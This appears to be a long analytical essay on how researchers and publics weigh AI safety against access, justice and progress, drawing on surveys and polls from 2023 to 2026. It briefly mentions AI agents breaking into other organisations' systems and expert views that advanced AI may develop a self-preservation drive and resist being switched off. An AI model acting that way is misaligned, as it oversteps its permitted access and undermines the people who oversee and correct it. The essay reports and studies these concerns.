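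The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the charge of distraction "simply is not true", but the study doesn't support so broad a claim. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulation or whose expertise governments seek. Even if the public worries about both kinds of harm, a minister can have time to address only one, and the two must compete for money within a fixed research budget.

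### Exclusion as a danger

Many governments in poorer countries fear that AI will make rich countries richer and leave everyone else further behind. The first objective of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, is to close "all digital divides". The African Union's AI strategy from the same year is subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". Both documents also call for safe AI, but they treat access as urgent, which people debating superintelligence rarely do.

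Some researchers think the usual debate ignores poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but questions why it should count as the most important risk. It argues that the usual list of present harms also misses much of what AI could do to poorer countries, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that took place even before large language models.

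The argument for access combines an empirical premise, that AI will greatly benefit people who can use it, with a value judgement, that a fair distribution gives those benefits to people who have little. On the simplest version of Jones's assumptions about well-being, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income, and a prioritarian would give that person's gain still more weight. The same values can support launching superintelligence early, as Bostrom argued, but access to existing systems is much less risky.

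Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that, in a trial in Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. If a safety review kept the tutor out of schools for a year, pupils in their last year would leave without using it, and a later launch would come too late for them.

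How much pupils lose depends on what the safety measure restricts. A safeguard that blocks questions about dangerous viruses does not stop anyone from learning fractions. Pausing the training of more powerful models would leave the present tutor running, though pupils would wait longer for a better one. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against limiting access to existing systems than against slowing the development of new ones. It was also short, covered one subject and tested the company's own product.

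Stronger students gained most. If the stronger half gained 0.40 standard deviations and the weaker half 0.12, the average would also be 0.26, but the gap between the halves would grow by 0.28. Prioritarians would welcome both gains but would prefer a tutor that did more for the weaker half. Egalitarians would also object to the wider gap. Access can thus help a poor country catch up while increasing inequality within it.

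Access to AI can also create the harms that AI ethicists criticise. A country may gain cheap AI tutors, but also badly paid jobs labelling data for the companies that make the tutors. Gebru calls for those workers to get better terms, which access alone does not provide.

### A position based on human dignity

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII responded to industrialisation by defending workers' rights to a fair wage and to form associations. The choice of date connects AI with the treatment of workers as well as with future dangers.

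If we start from human dignity, each person has a worth that does not depend on intelligence, income or usefulness, and nobody may treat a person merely as a means to a larger total. This rules out running a profitable system on exploited labour, and it also counts against risking people's lives for the sake of progress. It supports access where exclusion would deny people a decent education. Someone who holds this view might still object to replacing a teacher with a machine, even if test scores rose, because children need to be known and cared for by other people. The trial in Sierra Leone avoided that objection by keeping teachers in charge.

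Appeals to dignity are more useful for identifying wrongs than for ranking them. They give a government a reason not to sacrifice data workers to economic growth, but little help in dividing a budget between protecting those workers and preventing a catastrophe. The government still needs some way of weighing how many people are affected, how badly off they are and how likely the harm is.

### Where safety, justice and access agree

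Some measures serve all three goals. AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and found that safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. Testing a model in more places and languages would make it fairer and more useful to people outside the main markets. It would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because an attacker can exploit any language where the safeguards are weak.

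Independent audits can serve several purposes as well. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the tools researchers use to look for dangerous behaviour inside a model could also help auditors find discrimination. They propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists misuse and treats different groups fairly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a further reason for cooperation, arguing that AI's present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society that cannot agree on basic facts will find it harder to respond to a pandemic.

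Other measures serve one goal but hinder another. Publishing a model's weights lets a university in a poor country run it without a foreign company's permission, but it lets criminals do the same. Verifying users limits misuse but can make access less fair. When biomedical researchers apply for access to Anthropic's Mythos, for example, a small laboratory may find it harder to prove its credentials than a famous one. Paying for independent checks of small laboratories would reduce that unfairness without giving everyone the same access. Strict rules against bias can also limit access if a company decides that a small market doesn't justify the cost of meeting them.

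Slowing the most powerful new systems while spreading existing ones is easier to defend. Pupils in Sierra Leone would keep their tutor, and rich countries could pay to extend it to others. People would still lose out if they needed something only a more powerful system could provide, such as a cure for a disease that current tools cannot treat. Some of them would be among the world's poorest, and a cheaper tutor would not compensate them for that loss.

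## What do AI researchers and developers value?

AI researchers decide what to build, and governments ask them for advice, so their values affect how much priority safety gets. Surveys reveal little about those values because most of the questions are about what will happen, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction. An example of a question about values is how large a risk of extinction someone would accept in return for a cure for cancer. Whether AI development should slow down is a question about both, since a person may say yes because they expect a disaster or because they think even a tiny risk is too much.

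### Thousands of forecasts

The best-known survey of the field consists mostly of forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers given in 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One question was about the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

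A forecast of a 5 per cent risk doesn't show whether the forecaster would accept it. Häggström would find that risk intolerable, while Bostrom's models sometimes recommend accepting a larger one. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers some questions that bear more directly on values. Researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have more priority than it did. That is a weak commitment, since even a small budget increase would satisfy it.

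Even the forecasts depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that median dates for human-level AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described AI that could do most human jobs or the full automation of labour.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran another in 2024. Replying to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", but the group's blog still listed none in January 2026. The nearest thing to a successor is a survey from outside the group. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most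 advanced models). Caution may have spread since 2023, though a different sample or question could also explain the change. The result also doesn't show whether the majority expect a disaster or simply refuse to take a small risk.

Individual researchers sometimes state both how large they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more and calls this "ridiculously high". Scott Aaronson, who would accept a risk of up to 2 per cent, would presumably agree that this is too high. Someone willing to accept 20 per cent could share Nanda's forecast and still want development to continue.

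High hopes for AI, like fears, are weak evidence of what people value. Suppose an AI company's staff were far more likely than the public to expect AI to make a major scientific discovery within a few years. People who expect such a discovery may want it sooner, later or not at all, so the difference would not show that staff care more about progress or less about safety.

### What worries researchers, and what they want

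For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked more directly about values. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They analysed 4,260 replies.

Two-thirds of these researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Most believed that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and they were much keener on government funding for AI in healthcare and education than in the military. These answers show concern about fairness and power, which are part of AI safety in the broad sense.

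Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source. That could conflict with narrow AI safety, but respondents were not given a definition of "open source" or asked to weigh openness against the risk of misuse, so we can't tell whether they would put openness or preventing misuse first.

The most widely quoted result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

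The answers about people's greatest worry are a weaker corrective than they look. No single worry got more than 11 per cent, and related answers about alignment, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears appear under other headings. Adding them gives at most 12 per cent. People's greatest worry also depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may worry most about misinformation because it is already happening, and still want governments to spend more on preventing extinction.

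About half of the respondents (51 per cent) thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than others to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of the others). Researchers who want very powerful AI quickly and those who fear it may have different values, or they may disagree about whether people can control it.

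O’Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Given a choice of priorities, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. The question is about values, but the word "acceptable" makes the first option hard to reject. The answers show that most respondents would not pursue AGI regardless of the risk, but not how much risk they would accept.

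Other surveys fix the main value judgement in advance. Respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025) helped to identify the technical problems whose solution would most reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. They could disagree about how to reduce that risk, but not about whether reducing it should be the goal. If the two thresholds are meant to be equally serious, they imply a value of $100 million per death, more than eight times the US Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life for 2021.

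### Tools or agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning, about 10 per cent of those he emailed. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

He identified two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Apart from that last opinion, these are mostly empirical premises.

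Field also asked when we should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while about a third of the respondents from industry wanted rapid development. These preferences were closely related to beliefs about whether we can control AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Those who thought we should never build AGI gave it an average of 1.8. Respondents may have based their preferred timing on their beliefs about control, or adopted beliefs that justified the timing they already wanted.

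Many respondents knew little about safety research. For example, 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were familiar with safety research also tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

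Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. His evidence is weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read about it. Field gave his respondents one of four short texts, most of them warnings about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A short text can't replace months of study, but a larger change would have supported his explanation.

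Respondents on both sides of the divide shared some views. Only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43 per cent considered those risks overstated, at least a fifth must have thought that the risks were overstated but that researchers should still be concerned about them.

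### Do safety researchers have different moral views?

A person can work on AI alignment purely for the sake of people alive today, which is the reason Matthew Barnett gives for supporting it. Critics nonetheless often treat AI safety researchers as longtermists. Roytburg and Miller write that effective altruism, which presents reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority, has heavily influenced the field. That influence explains where many of the field's ideas came from, but it doesn't show what each researcher believes.

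Testing the assumption would require asking alignment researchers, effective altruists and other machine-learning researchers the same moral questions, such as whether future people count equally or whether a small chance of extinction matters more than many certain deaths. Field's survey did not identify effective altruists, but it allows a rough comparison for safety researchers. The last three columns of the table show average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

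| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
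| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed most from academics over the first two statements, which are forecasts, and less over the last two, which are partly moral. But even the statement about welfare depends on whether an AI could feel anything. The sample of safety researchers is also too small to support conclusions about the whole profession. Their averages are all consistent with a group of just seven people, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. There is still little data on how far alignment researchers and effective altruists differ morally from other machine-learning researchers.

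### Researchers and the public

Researchers expect more good from AI than the public does. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent in a 2023 survey of the British public.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes a similar difference in the United States. In 2024 the Pew Research Center polled more than 5,000 US adults and 1,013 AI experts for a report published in 2025. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive long-term effect, compared with 17 per cent of the public. These answers are mainly forecasts, although people also need values to decide what counts as positive. Support for more regulation is closer to a value judgement, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that Pew's experts and public shared it.

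Loakman and Lin ran a survey in 2025 and published it in November 2026. After filtering, they had 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public. They asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent". Among practitioners, 31 per cent said yes and 64 per cent said no, compared with 4 per cent and 90 per cent of the public. This question measures values more clearly than most, because people can agree on what companies do and still disagree about whether it is fair. Beliefs about how much better models would become could still affect the answers.

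Loakman and Lin recruited a non-random sample through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey responses. About 30 per cent of the public group worked in technology, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the group. Only 10 per cent of the public group and 33 per cent of practitioners expected AI to have a good long-term effect, compared with 17 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of experts in Pew's survey. Both groups may therefore have been unusually pessimistic, or opinion may have worsened since 2024. The practitioners' view of training data is more credible because it resembles that of the much larger UCL sample.

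### Leaving moral questions to others

Some people who work in AI don't see moral choices as part of their job. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 44 AI professionals, conducting 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One, whom they call Edward, described AI as a collection of methods that a government could use to track dissidents or a scientist could use to count whales. He said it "doesn't have any moral component".

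When the interviewers asked about trade-offs between values, some people denied that there were any. Davood, for example, thought an unethical product would not sell. Others accepted that trade-offs exist but expected somebody else to make them. Diana thought companies would recruit outsiders to do it. Marco, who held a senior post in AI policy, saw his role as explaining the options to the people who would choose.

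Exceptions included Manish, who said developers could not "blindly close our eyes" and blame biased data, and Erik, who said he had blocked a government project offered to his company that would have automated a university's scholarship decisions. Anthis and colleagues recruited people from the attendance lists of LinkedIn events, so managers and keen networkers are probably overrepresented. The interviews are evidence that these attitudes exist, but they don't measure how common they are.

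*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) found some signs of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists take care of research and society takes care of its uses. Researchers wanted the public involved once the technology exists, not when researchers choose its direction. Yet two-thirds of the same respondents would hold creators responsible for what their systems do. Researchers may find it easier to accept responsibility in principle than to decide whether their own project should go ahead.

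Leaving moral choices to others can be a reasonable form of modesty, since an engineer has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. But somebody has to decide before the product ships, and if the engineers, policy staff and executives each leave it to someone else, the company will probably do whatever is most profitable.

### Who answers, and who employs them

Between 90 and 96 per cent of the people Field and the UCL team contacted are missing from the results. UCL's official response rate of 7.6 per cent matches the share of people invited who started the questionnaire, but it analysed replies from only 4.3 per cent.

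Nobody knows which way self-selection biases surveys of AI researchers. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to be heard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the opposite concern, that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. The effect can be large. At the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a self-selected audience gave a median extinction risk of 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. If a third of the profession favoured a slowdown and were twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey about it, they would make up half of the respondents.

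Employers could influence the answers too. UCL's respondents from companies were more likely than the others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But companies have an obvious financial interest in training data, and 43 per cent of industry researchers would still require creators' explicit permission, compared with 47 per cent of academics. Working for a company doesn't seem to determine people's answers, at least in an anonymous survey.

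Staff polls can miss the people who object most strongly, because those people may have resigned. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Surveys of the wider field can underrepresent company staff. More than three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, but companies build the most advanced systems, so we know least about the values of the people building them, whose choices matter most.

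### How much of the disagreement is about values?

To isolate values, we need to compare people who make the same forecast but want different things. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions about whether AI could have subjective experience, such as feeling pain.

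| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such systems exist by 2034 (median) | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that they exist by 2100 (median) | 70% | 60% |
| Confidence needed before giving an AI some moral consideration (median) | 65% | 67% |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 17% agree | 41% agree |
| Governments should regulate them now | 41% agree | 66% agree |
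| They would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% agree | 59% agree |

The two groups did not differ significantly in when they expected such systems to arrive, but they did differ in the policies they preferred. This difference need not come from values, because the public also thought these systems more dangerous, and that forecast is a good reason to want more restrictions. The groups barely differed on the most clearly moral questions. They needed almost the same confidence before giving an AI moral consideration, and both were divided over whether to protect such an AI's welfare for its own sake. The remaining difference in policy might reflect how much each group values free research or trusts governments, but Dreksler and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

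The evidence therefore shows some disagreement among researchers over values, mostly about training data, openness and AI welfare. On catastrophe, it mainly shows disagreement over facts, above all whether people will be able to control advanced AI. But surveys have covered those facts far more often than the disputed values, so their results can't show that values matter less. No survey described here included questions about how much weight future generations deserve, or whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

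A better survey would give every researcher the same forecast. It could ask them to suppose that launching a system now has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure most diseases, and that waiting ten years would halve the risk. If they still disagreed about when to launch, different estimates of the system's risks and benefits could not be the reason. Researchers would also answer using their own forecasts, and comparing the two sets of answers would show roughly how much of the dispute about speed comes from values.

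## What do publics want from AI policy?

Most people who would bear the risks of AI have no part in developing it, and they expect less good from it than researchers do. American pollsters asked about the pace of AI repeatedly in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and Amodei had called for slower development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a late September poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent not fast enough.

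The pollsters also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The table combines Labow's summary with the rounded results in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

| Goal | Adults who call it extremely or very important | Difference between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Little |
| Protecting US workers | About 8 in 10 | Little |
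| Minimising environmental harm | Most | Democrats higher |
| Growing the US economy | Most | Republicans higher |
| Promoting innovation | About half | Little |
| Competing with countries such as China | Slightly under half | Republicans higher |

People could call every goal very important, so these answers don't show what they would give up. If eight in ten rate human control highly and more than half rate growth highly, at least three in ten must rate both highly. At least 16 per cent of adults also rated control highly but did not think AI was developing too fast.

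Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the pace too fast (76 per cent against 54). They agree about control and jobs but differ more over growth and rivalry with China, two of the main reasons politicians give for not slowing down. People under 30 were more concerned about the pace than those aged 60 or over. That fits Bostrom's models, in which the young gain most from waiting, but it may also be because young people have longer careers ahead for AI to disrupt.

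### Five polls, five questions

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the AP-NORC poll with four others. Depending on the poll, between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Pace of "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
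| CBS News/YouGov, September | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | What US companies should do about "developing powerful AI systems" | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, move faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, September | Pace of AI technology "in the U.S." | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
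| The Economist/YouGov, October | Whether AI "is advancing too quickly or too slowly" | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

The rise from 59 per cent in January to 71 per cent in October does not establish a trend, because the two polls asked different questions. Fox asked about the use of AI and The Economist about its progress, and someone might welcome better models but dislike the spread of chatbots in offices. A better test is Quinnipiac's question about whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, which it asked twice. The share who said no rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). This modest increase came before the autumn's warnings.

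People can think that AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down. A majority of Republicans told AP-NORC that the pace was too fast, but only 41 per cent of Republicans in a CBS poll said that companies should slow down or stop. Some Republicans may believe that a slowdown would help China, or that government would manage it badly. The CBS interviews also began three days after President Trump rejected a slowdown, which may have influenced his supporters.

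### Why "slow down" does better than "stop"

Neither option won a majority alone. Quinnipiac's 77 per cent and CBS's 55 per cent are the totals for both options, and "slow down" was the more popular in both polls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* accordingly reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

"Slow down" benefits from being the middle option. If everyone in the CBS poll had to choose between two options and picked the one closer to their own view, slowing down would beat stopping by 87 per cent to 12, because people who favour the current pace or a faster one would prefer it to a halt. It would also beat the current pace, by 55 to 44, because people who want a halt would support it. "Slow down" is also vague, so someone who wants a six-week delay and someone who wants a ten-year delay can both choose it.

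A halt also has a more obvious drawback for people who use AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool and that 27 per cent use AI every day. Stopping development need not shut down existing tools, but a respondent could easily think it would.

Support for stopping AI work was 30 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll and 12 per cent in the CBS poll. Quinnipiac's options were to stop or slow down work only on powerful systems, and only "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS asked about all AI research and development and gave no end date or reason for stopping. The polls took place within ten days of each other, so the wording probably explains more of the gap than any change of opinion.

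A large majority of voters can support a halt to AI development if the poll question describes it favourably. Common Dreams reported a poll by the firm Data for Progress in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence. Agreeing with a proposal that promises safety is easier than picking "stop" from a list that includes "slow down". The question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted both.

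In September, the news organisation Politico found less support for a pause, with 48 per cent of more than 2,000 adults agreeing that AI was now advanced enough to justify one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Nearly a fifth of Americans must therefore see that chance without supporting a pause. They may be willing to take the risk, which would be a value judgement, or they may doubt that a pause would reduce it.

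### What happens when safety has a price?

Support for AI safety stays high when pollsters mention a trade-off. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent backed independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81 per cent considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14 per cent put innovation first. When Fox offered voters a similar choice in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

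These results count against the idea that the public wants to win the race whatever the consequences. But the trade-off is vague, since "slows down" could mean a delay of a month or a generation, and the downside appears to fall on companies or the country rather than on the respondent. A respondent who thinks AI will do more harm than good, as 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's did, may not see slower development as a drawback.

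Politico's poll included the view that developers should keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, so respondents were told what a pause would sacrifice. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 58 per cent supported a pause and 28 per cent preferred to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 44 per cent for a pause and 40 per cent for continuing. Support for safety looks much weaker here than in Quinnipiac's question about standards, but the mention of benefits may not be the reason, because a pause is a stronger measure than a standard.

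None of these questions stated how many years of medical progress or how much income people would lose. A choice experiment could. Researchers would show each person pairs of policies that differ in, for example, the chance of a catastrophe, the yearly cost to a household and the delay before a new cancer treatment arrives. From thousands of choices, they could estimate how long a delay or how high a cost people will accept for a given reduction in risk.

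Shulman and Thornley's package suggests suitable prices. Its $400 billion cost comes to roughly $120 a year for ten years for each of about 330 million Americans. It would cut each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per statistical life, that is worth $10,000 to each person, or $1,000 a year. Someone who values this risk like other risks of death should accept the package at $120 a year and refuse it at $1,500. Someone who would pay $1,500 may care about more than their own survival, such as their children or humanity's future.

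Putting AI safety first also takes attention away from other problems. In an April survey published by Puck (2026), voters chose the two biggest issues facing the country, and 3 per cent chose AI while 46 per cent chose the cost of living. AI has become more prominent since then, but *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that it still ranked last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said AI was moving too fast. Most people therefore seem to put safety ahead of speed within AI policy, but still care more about the cost of living than about AI policy. A political group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the September poll. Such a group would have hoped for AI to rank higher, which makes the low ranking more credible.

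### Control by whom, and over what?

"Human control" could mean that people can switch off a superintelligence, that a person decides who gets a loan, or that voters rather than billionaires decide how AI develops. These meanings correspond to different values and policies. The poll for Bores's group was partly about the third meaning, and majorities in both parties agreed that the public should decide the future of AI.

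There is some evidence for each meaning:

- **Survival.** In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.
- **Misuse.** When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.
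- **Decisions about individuals.** Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.
- **Jobs.** In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters lean towards economic disruption as a greater worry than AI escaping human control.
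- **Distrust of companies.** The same 78 per cent share told CBS that the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Many people have several of these worries at once. A survey by the consultancy Narrative Strategies let 1,033 registered voters choose as many concerns as they liked. Misinformation and scams came first with 59 per cent, followed by privacy with 50, job losses with 48, and loss of control over powerful AI with 46. Half of Republicans chose loss of control, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it does not support the idea that Democrats favour a slowdown because they fear losing control more.

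Whether people would accept faster AI development, and in return for what, depends on what worries them about it. A person who fears unemployment might drop their objection if the government guaranteed their income. Someone who distrusts AI companies might accept a system from a public laboratory that they would reject from a company, while someone who fears extinction would reject it from either. Pollsters could test this by asking supporters of a slowdown whether they would still want one if a particular problem were solved.

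Poll results also depend on the answers offered. Fox News (2026) reported in April that 51 per cent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent chose Republicans. AP-NORC allowed people to reject both parties, and 39 per cent did. Many of the voters in the Fox poll were probably choosing the party they distrusted less, even though the result makes it look as if almost everyone trusts one of the parties on AI.

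Opinions about the risk can also change within an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and responses to one talk are weak evidence of lasting opinion. But if newcomers' estimates change this easily, a poll taken during a month of alarming news may reflect that news more than people's settled values.

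### Outside the United States

American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of people in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 39 per cent of Americans and 36 per cent of people in the Netherlands agreed.

People in poorer countries may expect more from AI, as the argument for access there would suggest, rather than care less about safety. The question was about products people use, not superintelligence. Ipsos also interviews people online, so its samples in poorer countries tend to be more urban, educated and connected than the population as a whole. These samples largely miss farmers without internet access, who might gain or lose most from AI.

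Income doesn't explain the whole pattern either. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea, which is far richer than Brazil. Trust in government varied even more, with 89 per cent of Indians but only 44 per cent of Americans trusting their own country to regulate AI effectively. An Indian who is relaxed about AI may therefore want it controlled as tightly as a worried American does, but expect the government to do it. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither measured how much growth people would trade for a lower risk of catastrophe.

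### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Parfit believed that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of humanity. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether ordinary people agree. They studied 2,507 people, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students.

Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted participants who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

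Different groups saw different versions of the question. These are the approximate results of the main experiment.

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Humans die, with no further information | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile but kills nobody | 47% |
| Humans die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% |
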